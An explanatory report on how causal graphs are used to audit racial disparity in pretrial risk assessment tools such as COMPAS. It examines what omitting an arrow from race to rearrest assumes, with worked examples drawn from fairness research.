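# Causal graphs for auditing racial disparity in algorithmic risk assessment, and the assumption that race has no direct effect on outcomes

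## What is a causal graph, and what does a missing arrow say?

Courts in many parts of the United States use statistical tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Black and white defendants differ in their average scores and rearrest rates, and researchers who audit the tools disagree about why. Some of them start from a causal graph, a diagram of variables such as race, living conditions, score and rearrest, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Some of these graphs have no arrow from race to rearrest, which means they assume that race has no direct effect on rearrest, and the conclusions an audit can draw from them depend heavily on that assumption.

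### COMPAS and the dispute of 2016

A pretrial risk assessment is a tool for predicting whether someone released before trial will appear in court and avoid arrest, as the term is used in the UNC School of Government's *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina*. Judges consult the prediction when they decide whether to release a defendant and under what supervision. A current example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's characteristics and criminal history to separately predict missed court dates and new criminal activity (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025, *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*).

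COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe, now trading as equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered its questionnaire when they entered jail, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of rearrest, of violence and of failure to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Chiappa and Isaac (2019) explain in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* that the company ranks raw scores in tenths against a reference group, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of the predicted outcome. The exact formula is secret. People often describe it as using all 137 items of the questionnaire, but equivant disputes this in its *Official Response to Science Advances* and says most of the items are for assessing a defendant's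 needs.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of the Broward scores. It reported that the tool was wrong about Black and white defendants at similar rates, but more often rated Black defendants too high and white defendants too low. The counts are in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest within two years. Of 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had such a score (45%), compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had a low score. Northpointe replied that a score should mean the same thing to a judge whatever the defendant's race, and by that standard the tool did well: 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high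 score went on to a new arrest. ProPublica stood by its findings, arguing that things look very different to a defendant wrongly given the higher label.

Both sides had their figures right, and no adjustment of the tool could have satisfied both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with the identity FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the share of a group that police arrest again, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate. In Broward, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a tool had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% for both groups, its false positive rate would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because p differs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent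 Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. The only exceptions are perfect prediction and groups with equal outcome rates.

### From correlations to causes

The impossibility result takes the gap between 51% and 39% as given and does not explain why it exists, which for many critics of risk tools was the real question. Chiappa and Isaac point out that police concentrate patrols and stops in a small number of neighbourhoods, often poor and disproportionately non-white, so arrest rates partly reflect where officers are looking. A tool that predicted every rearrest without error would pass both ProPublica's and Northpointe's tests, but it would still fully reproduce any racial discrimination in the arrests.

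A more general difficulty is that equal error rates and equal predictive value depend only on the observed data, meaning the joint frequencies of race, score and outcome. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses two scenarios from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro that have plainly different social meanings but identical data. No criterion based only on the data can distinguish them. The example requires a coincidence in which some variables that affect one another are statistically unrelated, but the paper argues that such coincidences arise naturally when someone designs a predictor. Kilbertus and colleagues propose asking what an analyst is willing to assume about how the data came about, instead of which fairness criterion is right. A causal graph is a way of writing those assumptions down.

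### Nodes, arrows and paths

Take four variables: race D, age A, the number of prior arrests R, and the score band M. Suppose that police arrest Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, that older people have had more years in which to collect arrests, and that the tool gives higher scores to young people and to people with long records. Suppose too that race and age are unrelated among defendants. The graph has four arrows:

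D → R,  A → R,  R → M,  A → M

The nodes of a causal graph are variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second directly, that is, not through any other variable in the graph. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. It represents a set of equations, one for each variable that has causes in the graph. Here, R is some function of D, A and chance, and M is some function of R, A and chance, so arrows run from D and A to R, and from R and A to M. The graph shows which variables each function depends on, but not the form of the function.

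A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. A directed path follows the arrows forward, and one variable influences another only along directed paths. On the directed path D → R → M, prior arrests are a mediator because they transmit an effect of race to the score. Age is a confounder of R and M because it affects both, which makes them move together for a reason other than R's effect on M.

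On the path D → R ← A, prior arrests are instead a collider, meaning that both arrows point into R. Race and age are unrelated among all defendants in the example, but among those with exactly three prior arrests, Black defendants will tend to be younger because they took fewer years to reach three. Holding the common effect fixed makes its causes appear related, although neither affects the other.

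Statisticians use a rule called d-separation to read such consequences off any graph. A path is blocked if the analyst holds fixed a variable on it that is not a collider, or if it contains a collider and the analyst holds fixed neither that collider nor anything the collider affects. If the graph is correct and every path between two variables is blocked, the variables must be statistically independent. In the example, two paths join race to score. Fixing R blocks the first, D → R → M, but unblocks the second, D → R ← A → M, because R is a collider on that path. So comparing defendants with equal records leaves a link between race and score through age, even though the graph has no arrow from D to M. Fixing both record and age blocks both paths.

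That last claim can be checked. ProPublica ran a regression that adjusted for age, gender, prior arrests, the degree of the current charge and later rearrest, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to score above low. If the four-arrow graph described COMPAS correctly, fully adjusting for record and age would have removed the difference. The graph may be missing an arrow from race to score. Or the regression may have left another path open, such as through a questionnaire answer that differs by race or through age differences within its three broad age groups. The regression alone cannot show which explanation is right.

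Causal graphs also use a two-headed arrow to represent unmeasured causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines this arrow as a common cause that the graph omits. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Plečko and Bareinboim draw one between race and age and another between race and gender in their graph of the Broward data.

### The do-operator

Observing that a variable has a value is different from setting it to that value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(R = r) means setting R to r from outside. This replaces the function that determined R with the constant r in the equations and removes only the arrows into R from the graph.

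Invented numbers show how far the two can diverge. Let half the defendants be young and half older, and let 20% of the young and 60% of the older ones have long records. A young defendant has a 50% chance of a high score with a short record and 80% with a long one; for an older defendant the chances are 10% and 40%. A long record therefore adds 30 percentage points at either age. Yet a plain comparison finds high scores among 50% of people with long records and 37% of people with short ones, a gap of only 13 points, because those with long records are mostly older and age pulls their scores down. To recover the effect of setting the record, the analyst computes the chance of a high score at each age and then averages over the ages in the whole population:

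Pr(M = high | do(R = r)) = Σₐ Pr(M = high | R = r, A = a) × Pr(A = a)

This gives 60% and 30%, and the correct gap of 30 points. The method, called back-door adjustment, works when the variables in the sum block every path that begins with an arrow into R and when R affects none of them. The analyst uses the graph to check these conditions, so a wrong graph gives a wrong effect, and the error does not show up in the data.

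No arrow enters D (race) in the four-arrow graph, so setting race removes no arrows, and a simple comparison of Black and white defendants' scores gives the effect of race on the score. That would no longer hold if a double-headed arrow connected race to some other influence on the score. It is harder to say what setting a person's race could mean, and Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on proxies for race, such as a name.

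### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of race on the chance of a high score is the difference that setting race makes when everything downstream may respond: Pr(M = high | do(D = 1)) − Pr(M = high | do(D = 0)), with 1 for Black and 0 for white defendants. A direct effect is the part that passes through no other variable in the graph. To isolate it, the analyst sets the mediator as well. With prior arrests as the mediator, the definition in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) becomes

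CDE(r) = Pr(M = high | do(D = 1, R = r)) − Pr(M = high | do(D = 0, R = r))

where CDE stands for controlled direct effect. In the four-arrow graph it is zero for every r, since setting R cuts the only route from race to score. Merely comparing defendants who happen to have the same record would not give zero, because of the collider: the Black defendants would be younger and would score higher for it. Setting R also deletes the arrow from age to record, and the collider goes with it.

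Discrimination cases in American law concern a direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) quotes a 1996 appeals court ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The standard worked example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to gain a place. Plečko and Bareinboim fit a simple model to that gap. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments; an arts department admits 10% of applicants and a science department 80%, regardless of gender. Women's overall chance is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 80% = 45%, and men's is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 80% = 59%. The total effect is 14 points, and the controlled direct effect is zero in both kinds of department. A different model, in which men and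 women choose departments alike and every department favours men by 14 points, produces the same overall gap with no indirect effect. These two models can be told apart with admission figures by department, but not with the totals alone. Court files hold no figures for many of the social conditions that lie between race and rearrest.

Indirect effects are harder to define, because an analyst cannot block a direct arrow by holding a variable fixed. Pearl solved this by combining two hypothetical worlds. The natural indirect effect at Berkeley is the change in women's admission rate if they chose departments as men do but the university still treated them as women. The rate would rise from 45% to 59%, which accounts for the entire 14-point gap. The natural direct effect, which is zero here, is the change if the university treated women as men but they kept their own choices of department.

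The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in this model because its arithmetic is simple. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The drug cures this patient, so the total effect is positive. But the natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing if the patient still takes no aspirin, and the natural indirect effect is zero, because aspirin does nothing without the drug. The controlled direct effect is zero without aspirin and positive with it. Anyone claiming that a direct effect is zero therefore needs to specify which direct effect they mean, and at what level of the mediators.

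A claim that race has no direct effect on outcomes also needs to specify the graph because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, directness is relative to the variables the modeller includes. In their graph of the COMPAS data, Chiappa and Isaac draw an arrow directly from race to rearrest, and explain that this influence runs through neighbourhood, which the data do not record. If neighbourhood were added as a node, the same influence would become indirect, even if everyone's beliefs about what happens in Broward County stayed the same.

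### Drawn arrows and missing arrows

Plečko and Bareinboim stress that the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows, though people new to these diagrams tend to look for them in the arrows that are drawn. An arrow from race to score means that the function that determines the score may use race, but need not. In their Berkeley model, the graph has an arrow from gender to admission with a coefficient of zero. The graph is still correct, and it would also be correct if the coefficient were 0.14. Usage varies somewhat for drawn arrows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a drawn arrow means that one variable makes a real difference to the other under at least some setting of the remaining variables. Usage does not vary in this way for missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the direct effect is exactly zero, and leaving out a double-headed arrow means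 assuming that the two variables have no hidden common cause.

Leaving out an arrow assumes that the direct effect is exactly zero for every member of the population, not just on average. In *Causal Diagrams*, Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020) advise epidemiologists to draw the arrow if they suspect a direct effect in even one person, or are unwilling to rule one out. If a factor hastened an event for half the population and delayed it equally for the other half, the average effect could be zero, but the arrow would still belong in the graph.

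A cautious analyst who is unsure about an arrow draws it, but each added arrow opens paths and leaves fewer independencies to test or reason from. Omitting the arrow gives a graph that implies more but is more likely to be false. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) omits the arrow from race (D) to time to rearrest (τ). On Suzuki and colleagues' reading of such graphs, this means that changing race while holding social context and score fixed would not make any defendant's rearrest earlier or later.

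## How is the graph of race, context, score and rearrest drawn?

Han and colleagues build their graph from six variables. Race (D) is either majority or minority, which in the Broward data means white or Black. The score band (M) is low, medium or high. Context (U) covers housing, work, social support and other living conditions. The Broward data contain almost no information about these conditions. The other three variables are times.

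Time to rearrest (τ) runs from release to the next arrest for a new offence. Some people return to custody before that for something that is not a crime, such as missing a probation meeting, and the time until such a return is τ′. The observed time T is the smaller of the two, T = min{τ, τ′}, and the data also show which one it was. If a defendant goes back to jail on day 90 for missing a meeting, then T = 90, and we know only that τ is longer than 90 days. Statisticians call such a case censored. Counting day 90 as a rearrest would make τ look too short. Deleting the case would also bias estimates of τ if people who miss meetings tend to be those whom police would soon have arrested anyway.

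T therefore has two incoming arrows, from τ and from τ′. Without the arrow from τ′, T and τ would be the same variable, and an auditor could not represent someone whose time at liberty ended for another reason.

### The score and the court's decisions

Han and colleagues describe the score as a summary of a defendant's features, including race, which implies an arrow from D to M. COMPAS does not ask defendants for their race, as ProPublica noted in 2016, so this arrow must represent paths through variables that are not in the graph, such as the criminal record. People who live in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods acquire longer records, so context can also affect the score, which is a reason to draw an arrow from U to M.

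The arrow from race to score matters only if context affects rearrest. If context had no effect, fixing the band would block every path from D to τ, with or without this arrow. If context does have an effect, the arrow makes M a collider on the path D → M ← U → τ, and fixing the band opens that path. Suppose the tool gives Black defendants higher scores than white defendants in the same circumstances. The Black defendants it still rates as low risk will then tend to have unusually good circumstances, which delay their rearrest and hide part of any gap in which Black defendants are rearrested sooner.

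The arrow from M to τ is there because judges use the risk band when they decide on release and supervision, and those decisions can affect rearrest even though the band itself cannot. Han and colleagues use M as a proxy for these decisions as well as for the score. Close supervision may hasten a new arrest or prevent one. It also means more appointments to miss, which is a reason for the arrow from M to τ′. Without these two arrows, the graph would assume that the court's response to the score could not change what happened next.

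M is a good proxy only if judges treat everyone in a band alike. If a judge set stricter conditions for Black defendants than for white defendants in the same band, those conditions would affect rearrest through a path missing from the graph. The graph also has no separate node for age, although older defendants generally have lower scores and fewer rearrests. Anything that affects both M and τ has to be included in U or left out of the graph, so "context" may cover much more than housing and jobs.

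### Context and its dashed link to race

Context has arrows to both τ and τ′, because someone without stable housing or work is more likely to be arrested again and to miss an appointment. Han and colleagues set out to test these two arrows, and their null hypothesis removes both. Under that hypothesis, living conditions could influence rearrest only through the band. A defendant with a home and a steady job would have the same prospects after release as one with neither, if the tool rated both low risk. If the arrows exist, τ and τ′ share a cause, so the people who return to custody early may not be typical of their band.

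Written out, with a dashed two-headed arrow for the link between race and context, the graph is:

D ⇠⇢ U,  D → M,  U → M,  M → τ,  M → τ′,  U → τ,  U → τ′,  τ → T,  τ′ → T

No arrow runs from D to τ.

Han and colleagues call the dashed arrow associational. Such an arrow usually represents a hidden common cause but can also represent selection bias, and *COMPAS Analysis* allows either reading of the one between race and demographic variables. Housing fits the idea of a historical common cause well, because decades of segregation shaped both who counts as Black in the United States and where Black families live. Selection bias is also possible because the data include only people who were arrested. If race and poverty both affect the chance of arrest, the association between them among arrested people will differ from that in the general population.

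If the dashed associational link is the only connection between race and context, the graph has no arrow from D to U and so assumes that race does not affect context. This missing arrow matters nearly as much as the missing arrow from D to τ. Han and colleagues write that context may create spurious associations between race and time to rearrest, but these are spurious only if race does not itself affect context. Setting race by the intervention do(D = d) cuts the dashed link and leaves everyone's context unchanged, whereas an arrow D → U would remain and context would change along with race.

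Removing the dashed link would be hard to defend. Race would then be unrelated to housing and work among defendants, and the graph would have no path for the explanation Han and colleagues favour for lasting racial gaps, which is unequal access to housing and work. Only the collider path through the score would remain.

They define D as race as others perceive it. This makes the missing arrow from D to U easier to accept, because an officer who mistakes a Black defendant for white does not change where the defendant grew up. In *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems*, an earlier study that shares two authors with their paper, Han, Miller and colleagues (2024) note that the idea of manipulating a person's race is controversial, so they imagine two people in the same context who are identical except for how others perceive their race. Whether this fully answers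 the objections to treating race as a cause is disputed.

Landlords and employers also perceive race. A landlord who turns away an applicant for looking Black affects that person's housing, and an employer can affect someone's income in the same way. If D includes these perceptions, the graph needs an arrow from D to U. The graph as drawn makes most sense if D means race as the police and the courts perceive it, and U means conditions that were already in place when they perceived it.

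### Is neighbourhood a confounder or a mediator?

An invented example shows how much turns on this. Leave the score aside, and suppose that half of all defendants are Black and half white. Of the Black defendants, 60% live in heavily policed neighbourhoods, compared with 30% of the white defendants. Within a year police rearrest 50% of the people in those neighbourhoods and 30% of the people elsewhere, whatever their race. The rearrest rates are then

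Black: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%

White: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 30% = 36%

and the gap is 6 percentage points.

In one drawing, neighbourhood is a confounder (D ⇠⇢ U → τ), so setting a defendant's race does not change where they live. Because 45% of all defendants live in heavily policed areas, the rearrest rate is 39% whether everyone's race is set to Black or to white. The total effect of race is therefore zero, and the entire 6-point gap is spurious association.

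In the other drawing, neighbourhood is a mediator (D → U → τ), so setting race changes where people live. The rearrest rate is 42% under one setting and 36% under the other, so the total effect of race is 6 percentage points, all of it indirect.

Neither drawing has an arrow from race to rearrest, and the direct effect is zero in both. In both, the gap vanishes when people are compared within the same kind of neighbourhood, so no amount of data on these three variables could show which drawing is right. But race affects rearrest only in the second drawing. An auditor who requires equal outcomes under either setting of race would therefore pass this system on the first drawing and fail it on the second. A "spurious" gap is one that does not come from an effect of race. Calling it spurious does not make a Black defendant in a heavily policed neighbourhood any less likely to be in jail a year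 later.

Some researchers treat neighbourhood as a confounder and others treat it as a mediator. In Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model, an analyst sorts every variable other than race and the outcome into confounders, which race does not affect, and mediators, which it may affect. They give zip code as an example of a confounder and education as an example of a mediator. Chiappa and Isaac, however, describe neighbourhood in Broward County as a channel through which race influences rearrest. The sorting determines how much of a gap the standard model counts as spurious and how much as indirect. In COMPAS, non-white defendants are 9 percentage points more likely to be classified as high-risk. Plečko and Bareinboim say that some of this gap may come from the association of race with age or gender, some may run through juvenile and prior offence counts, and some may be direct.

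Health researchers have argued over the same choice for socioeconomic position. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* describes Kaufman and Cooper's argument that a person's race comes before every social or physical condition a study could measure, so in a racially stratified society all those conditions lie downstream of race. On that view, adjusting for income removes part of the effect under study. The review also presents the opposing view, that socioeconomic position is a confounder and the racial difference remaining after adjustment is the effect of race free of confounding. If socioeconomic position is in fact a mediator, the remaining difference is only the direct effect, and a researcher who treats it as a confounder will report too small an effect of race. Poor measurement of socioeconomic position can push the estimate upward,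 because adjustment then leaves some of the confounding in place.

The review suggests that timing may determine whether socioeconomic position is a confounder or a mediator. Position at birth can be a confounder, because it reflects history from before the person's own life. Position in adulthood is more likely to be a mediator, since by then other people have been responding to the person's race for decades.

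The single node U combines context from before and after the score. Context that affects the score must come before it, which in Broward usually means before or at entry to jail. But the housing, jobs and support that Han and colleagues use to explain gaps that emerge months after release are at least partly conditions of life after release. These later conditions may depend on the score, because a defendant whom a judge detains can lose a job or a flat, and on race, through landlords and employers. One node cannot be both a cause and an effect of M without creating a loop. Splitting U into earlier and later context would solve this. The dashed link would be right for earlier context, but later context would need an arrow from race.

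The neighbourhood example can be split in the same way. Suppose the share of defendants living in heavily policed areas is 30 percentage points higher among Black defendants than white defendants, with history accounting for 20 of those points and landlords' present refusals for the other 10. In this example, living in such an area adds 20 percentage points to the chance of rearrest. History then contributes 0.20 × 20 = 4 points of spurious association, and the refusals contribute 0.10 × 20 = 2 points of indirect effect. An auditor would need to know when and why people came to live where they do to find this split, and the Broward data do not include that information.

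Some variables are hard to split even with good records. Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant, in *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*, discuss facts that the judge decides, such as whether an offender's remorse is genuine or an assault was premeditated. These are legitimate grounds for a longer or shorter sentence, so a researcher who ignores them may mistake a real difference between cases for discrimination. But a prejudiced judge may be slower to see remorse in a Black offender, and adjusting for remorse would then hide some of the discrimination. Economists have tended to leave such variables out and criminologists to include them. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that neither choice identifies the effect, and propose that researchers report how much their estimates vary with the choice. In their own analysis of American federal courts, the estimates for Hispanic offenders varied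 too much to support a conclusion, while those for Black offenders were more consistent. An auditor of rearrest could likewise report the result under both ways of drawing context in the graph.

Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, raise a different worry, that neighbourhood is not a property of an individual. Graphs of this kind describe one person at a time, but a neighbourhood's poverty depends on everyone who lives there. Raising one resident's income changes the neighbourhood slightly for the others, and the neighbourhood in turn affects each resident's income. This breaks the usual assumption that an intervention on one person does not affect others, and it can create loops in the graph. In their model of college admissions, Tang and colleagues assume that race is unrelated to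 academic preparation once region is known. They say that region is not meant as a mediator of race in this model, and that the assumption expresses their premise that race is not an inherent factor in the ability to learn.

Their worry also applies to the neighbourhood example. If people perceived a single defendant's race differently tomorrow, the neighbourhood would be much the same, which favours the first drawing. The second drawing looks better if we instead imagine that landlords had never perceived anyone's race, because the neighbourhoods themselves would then be different. Han and colleagues' dashed link is a reasonable answer to the narrower question about one defendant whom the police and the courts might see differently, but it doesn't address how much race has to do with the conditions that the defendant lives in.

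### Other places for race in the graph

An analyst can also leave the causes of race out of the graph. Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, analyse the COMPAS data with race as a root node, meaning a node that no arrow enters. They put race first by convention, because they are not modelling its causes, and say that this does not rule out hidden causes shared by race and the other variables.

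The convention limits what Fernandes Machado and colleagues can conclude. Their method gives each person in one group a counterpart in the other by shifting the mediators one at a time, in the order of the graph. For instance, a person whose number of prior offences is at the 70th percentile among comparable members of one group would receive the number at the 70th percentile among comparable members of the other. The difference in outcomes then divides into a part associated with the mediators and a remainder. Reading these parts as indirect and direct effects requires assuming, among other things, that nothing unobserved affects both the mediators and the outcome. Neighbourhood is an obvious candidate in Broward, because it can affect both prior and later arrests. The researchers therefore present their result as a breakdown of the difference between two groups and do not claim to have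 found an effect of race. In the invented example, they could say that the 6-point gap is associated with neighbourhood without deciding whether it was spurious or indirect, but they could not say what would happen if race were set to a different value.

The 2024 policing study draws an arrow from U to D, which makes race an effect of context. This makes sense because each case in the study is an incident rather than a person, and where an incident takes place affects the likely race of whoever is involved. It makes little difference to the graph's logic whether the link is dashed or an arrow from U to D, because in both cases a path from race back through context to the outcome is not an effect of race.

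The rest of that graph follows an incident through the system. Someone may report it, often by calling 911. The police may then stop the person involved, and after a stop they may take some action, such as a warning, an arrest or the use of force. Context can affect each of these steps, and so can race. So can criminality (C), which records whether the person really committed a crime and which no dataset shows. With C and U held fixed, the effect of race on police action splits into two factors:

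Pr(action | do(D = d), C = c, U = u) = Pr(report | D = d, C = c, U = u) × Pr(stop and action | report, D = d, C = c, U = u)

The first factor depends on the people who report incidents, and the second on the police. Using data on police stops and 911 calls, Han and colleagues found a disparity against Black and Hispanic people in New York, which racial bias in policing could explain. In New Orleans they found a disparity against white people, and they think this is probably because the public over-reports incidents involving minorities. If callers report Black residents on weaker grounds, a smaller share of those reports will lead to action, and the police will look harsher towards white residents.

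The policing graph omits only the arrow between race and criminality. It includes arrows from race to the report, the stop and the police action, each of which is a decision by someone who may be able to see the person involved. The time-to-rearrest graph has no separate node for offending. Since τ ends with an arrest, it depends on both what the defendant does and what the police do, so omitting the arrow from D to τ assumes that D has no direct effect on either.

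## What does leaving out the arrow say about race?

Han and colleagues take the missing arrow to mean that, with context and the algorithm-based decision fixed, "race itself does not make someone recidivate sooner or later". This could mean that no racial group is inherently more prone to crime, that anything linking race to rearrest counts as context or score, that the score carries all the relevant information about a defendant, or that nobody treats released people differently because of their perceived race. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

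### The exact statement

If the graph is correct, race is independent of time to rearrest given context and score:

Pr(τ > t | D = d, U = u, M = m) = Pr(τ > t | U = u, M = m) for every t, d, u and m

Under the graph's assumptions, someone who already knew a defendant's circumstances and score band could not predict the time to rearrest any better by learning the defendant's race. The same holds for τ′, the time until a defendant returns to custody for something like a missed probation meeting, because the graph has no arrow from race (D) to τ′ either.

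The equation follows from the missing arrow only if U includes every common cause of the score and rearrest, such as age. If U omitted one, a collider path would stay open within the band, and race would predict rearrest even without a direct effect.

To check the equation, an auditor would have to compare Black and white defendants in the same band and the same circumstances, but the Broward data contain almost nothing about circumstances. The table uses an invented low-risk band in which U represents only whether a defendant has secure housing. It gives the chance of rearrest within two years in three situations.

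| Situation | Defendants | Share in insecure housing | Rearrest, secure housing | Rearrest, insecure housing | Rearrest, whole band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only housing matters | Black | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| | white | 25% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Only perceived race matters | Black | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| | white | 25% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both matter, and they offset | Black | 25% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
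| | white | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Without housing records, an auditor sees only the last column. The rates there are 30% and 20% both when only housing matters, which makes the assumption true, and when only perceived race matters, which makes it false. Housing records would distinguish these cases, because among people with the same housing the gap disappears in the first and stays at 10 percentage points in the second. But in a real county, a gap that remained after adjusting for housing might still come from work, family support or some other part of U that nobody recorded. The statistical test that Han and colleagues build on the graph therefore takes the assumption as given.

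### Equal offending and unequal arrest

An arrow from race to rearrest need not mean that some racial groups are inherently more prone to crime, since τ also depends on what the police do. An analyst may still hesitate to draw the arrow because it looks like that claim.

Suppose that Black and white defendants with the same context and score offend equally often after release, at random times, averaging 0.4 offences a year. Suppose that police make an arrest for half of these offences when they see the person as Black, and for a quarter when they see the person as white. Arrests then come at average rates of 0.2 and 0.1 a year, and the chance of having no new arrest after t years is

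Black: Pr(τ > t) = e^(−0.2t)

White: Pr(τ > t) = e^(−0.1t)

Within two years, police rearrest 33% of the Black defendants and 18% of the white defendants. The average time to rearrest is 5 years for Black defendants and 10 for white defendants. The two groups are equally prone to crime, but a defendant's time to rearrest would change if officers saw the defendant as a different race, so the graph needs an arrow from race (D) to time to rearrest (τ).

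When D is defined as perceived race, it can affect a person's life only through what other people do in response. Leaving out the arrow therefore assumes that nobody's response to a released person's perceived race changes the time to rearrest, except through the score or context. Of the four readings, the one about equal treatment comes closest to what the graph requires.

It is also the one that is hardest to square with Han and colleagues' own introduction, which cites research suggesting that minority groups face disparate treatment from the first 911 call through policing, sentencing, and probation and parole decisions. If police are quicker to arrest a released person whom they see as Black, the graph needs an arrow from D to τ. If probation officers are quicker to report that person's missed meetings, it also needs an arrow from D to τ′.

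### Race and behaviour in Imai and Jiang's version

A similar assumption can be made about behaviour instead of arrest. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, sort defendants by whether they would commit a new crime if a judge detained them and whether they would if the judge released them. This gives four types. Nobody can observe a defendant's type directly, because each defendant experiences only one of the two decisions. A judge's decisions satisfy principal fairness if the detention rate within each type is the same whatever the defendant's race. Imai and Jiang illustrate this with invented numbers for two groups:

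| Type | Would commit a new crime | Group A: number detained | Group B: number detained | Detention rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | whether detained or released | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Preventable | only if released | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | only if detained | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Safe | in neither case | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% |

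The judge treats people of the same type alike, so the decisions are fair by Imai and Jiang's standard, but they fail three common statistical standards. The first is equal decision rates, which fails because group A has more people of the dangerous type, so the judge detains 50% of group A and 44% of group B. The second is calibration, or equal outcome rates among people who received the same decision. Of the people the judge detains, 60% in group A and 45% in group B commit a new crime. The third is equal decision rates among people with the same outcome. Of the people who commit a new crime, the judge had detained 60% in group A and 50% in group B.

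Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which this conflict disappears. Write S for a defendant's type and J for the judge's decision. If the mix of types is the same in every racial group, so that S is independent of D, then principal fairness implies all three statistical standards. The proof is short:

Pr(J, S | D) = Pr(J | S, D) × Pr(S | D) = Pr(J | S) × Pr(S)

Under principal fairness, the first factor does not depend on race (D), and neither does the second, because the mix of types is the same across races. Type and decision together determine whether a new crime occurs, so decisions and outcomes are jointly independent of race. All three standards follow from this independence.

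Imai and Jiang interpret an equal mix of types across racial groups as meaning that no group is inherently more dangerous than another. But they expect this condition to fail in many applications, because racial discrimination links race to socioeconomic conditions, which affect what people do. They therefore make a weaker assumption, that race does not directly affect a defendant's type. In their example graph, type is affected by the defendant's own experiences, parents' characteristics, and historical processes such as slavery and Jim Crow laws. Race affects experiences, but no arrow runs from race to type. They describe leaving out this arrow as an "axiomatic assumption" that belonging to a racial group does not in itself make anyone more dangerous.

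In this report's notation, where U stands for history, parents and experiences, their graph makes S independent of D given U. Theorem 1 then holds among people who share the same U. Imai and Jiang warn that this doesn't justify assessing fairness only among such people. If U is closely correlated with race, a judge could treat everyone with the same U alike and still discriminate against a racial group through U.

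Han and colleagues' graph differs from Imai and Jiang's in two respects. First, Imai and Jiang draw an arrow from race to experiences, so race can affect behaviour through social conditions, whereas Han and colleagues have only the dashed associational link between race and context. Second, a defendant's type in Imai and Jiang's graph depends on whether the defendant would commit a crime, not on how readily an officer makes an arrest. In the example with equal offending and unequal arrest, Imai and Jiang's assumption would be true and Han and colleagues' would be false.

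That advantage is harder to keep in practice, because court files usually record arrests and charges rather than crimes. Imai and Jiang show how to estimate the mix of types in each racial group if detention never makes anyone more likely to offend and the data include everything relevant the judge knew. But a researcher who uses arrests as a measure of crime will count some people as dangerous because police were watching them.

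### The "we're all equal" axiom

Fairness researchers have a better-known assumption about equality between groups. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities that a decision should ideally depend on from the measurements that stand in for them. For recidivism, one such quality is a person's propensity to commit crime, and a tool might try to capture it with family history of crime. Their axiom "we're all equal" holds that the ideal qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group:

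W(Gᵢ, Gⱼ) < ε for all groups i and j

Here ε is a small number and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. Under a rival axiom, "what you see is what you get", the measurements preserve the real differences between individuals almost exactly.

Leaving out the arrow assumes less than "we're all equal" in one respect, because it allows Black and white defendants to differ on average in their propensity to offend, as long as the difference comes from context. Friedler and colleagues also allow a second interpretation of their axiom, in which the groups differ but decision-makers should treat them as if they did not, because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control. That may be a good rule for a judge or a college, but it doesn't support a causal graph, which is supposed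 to describe what happens in Broward County.

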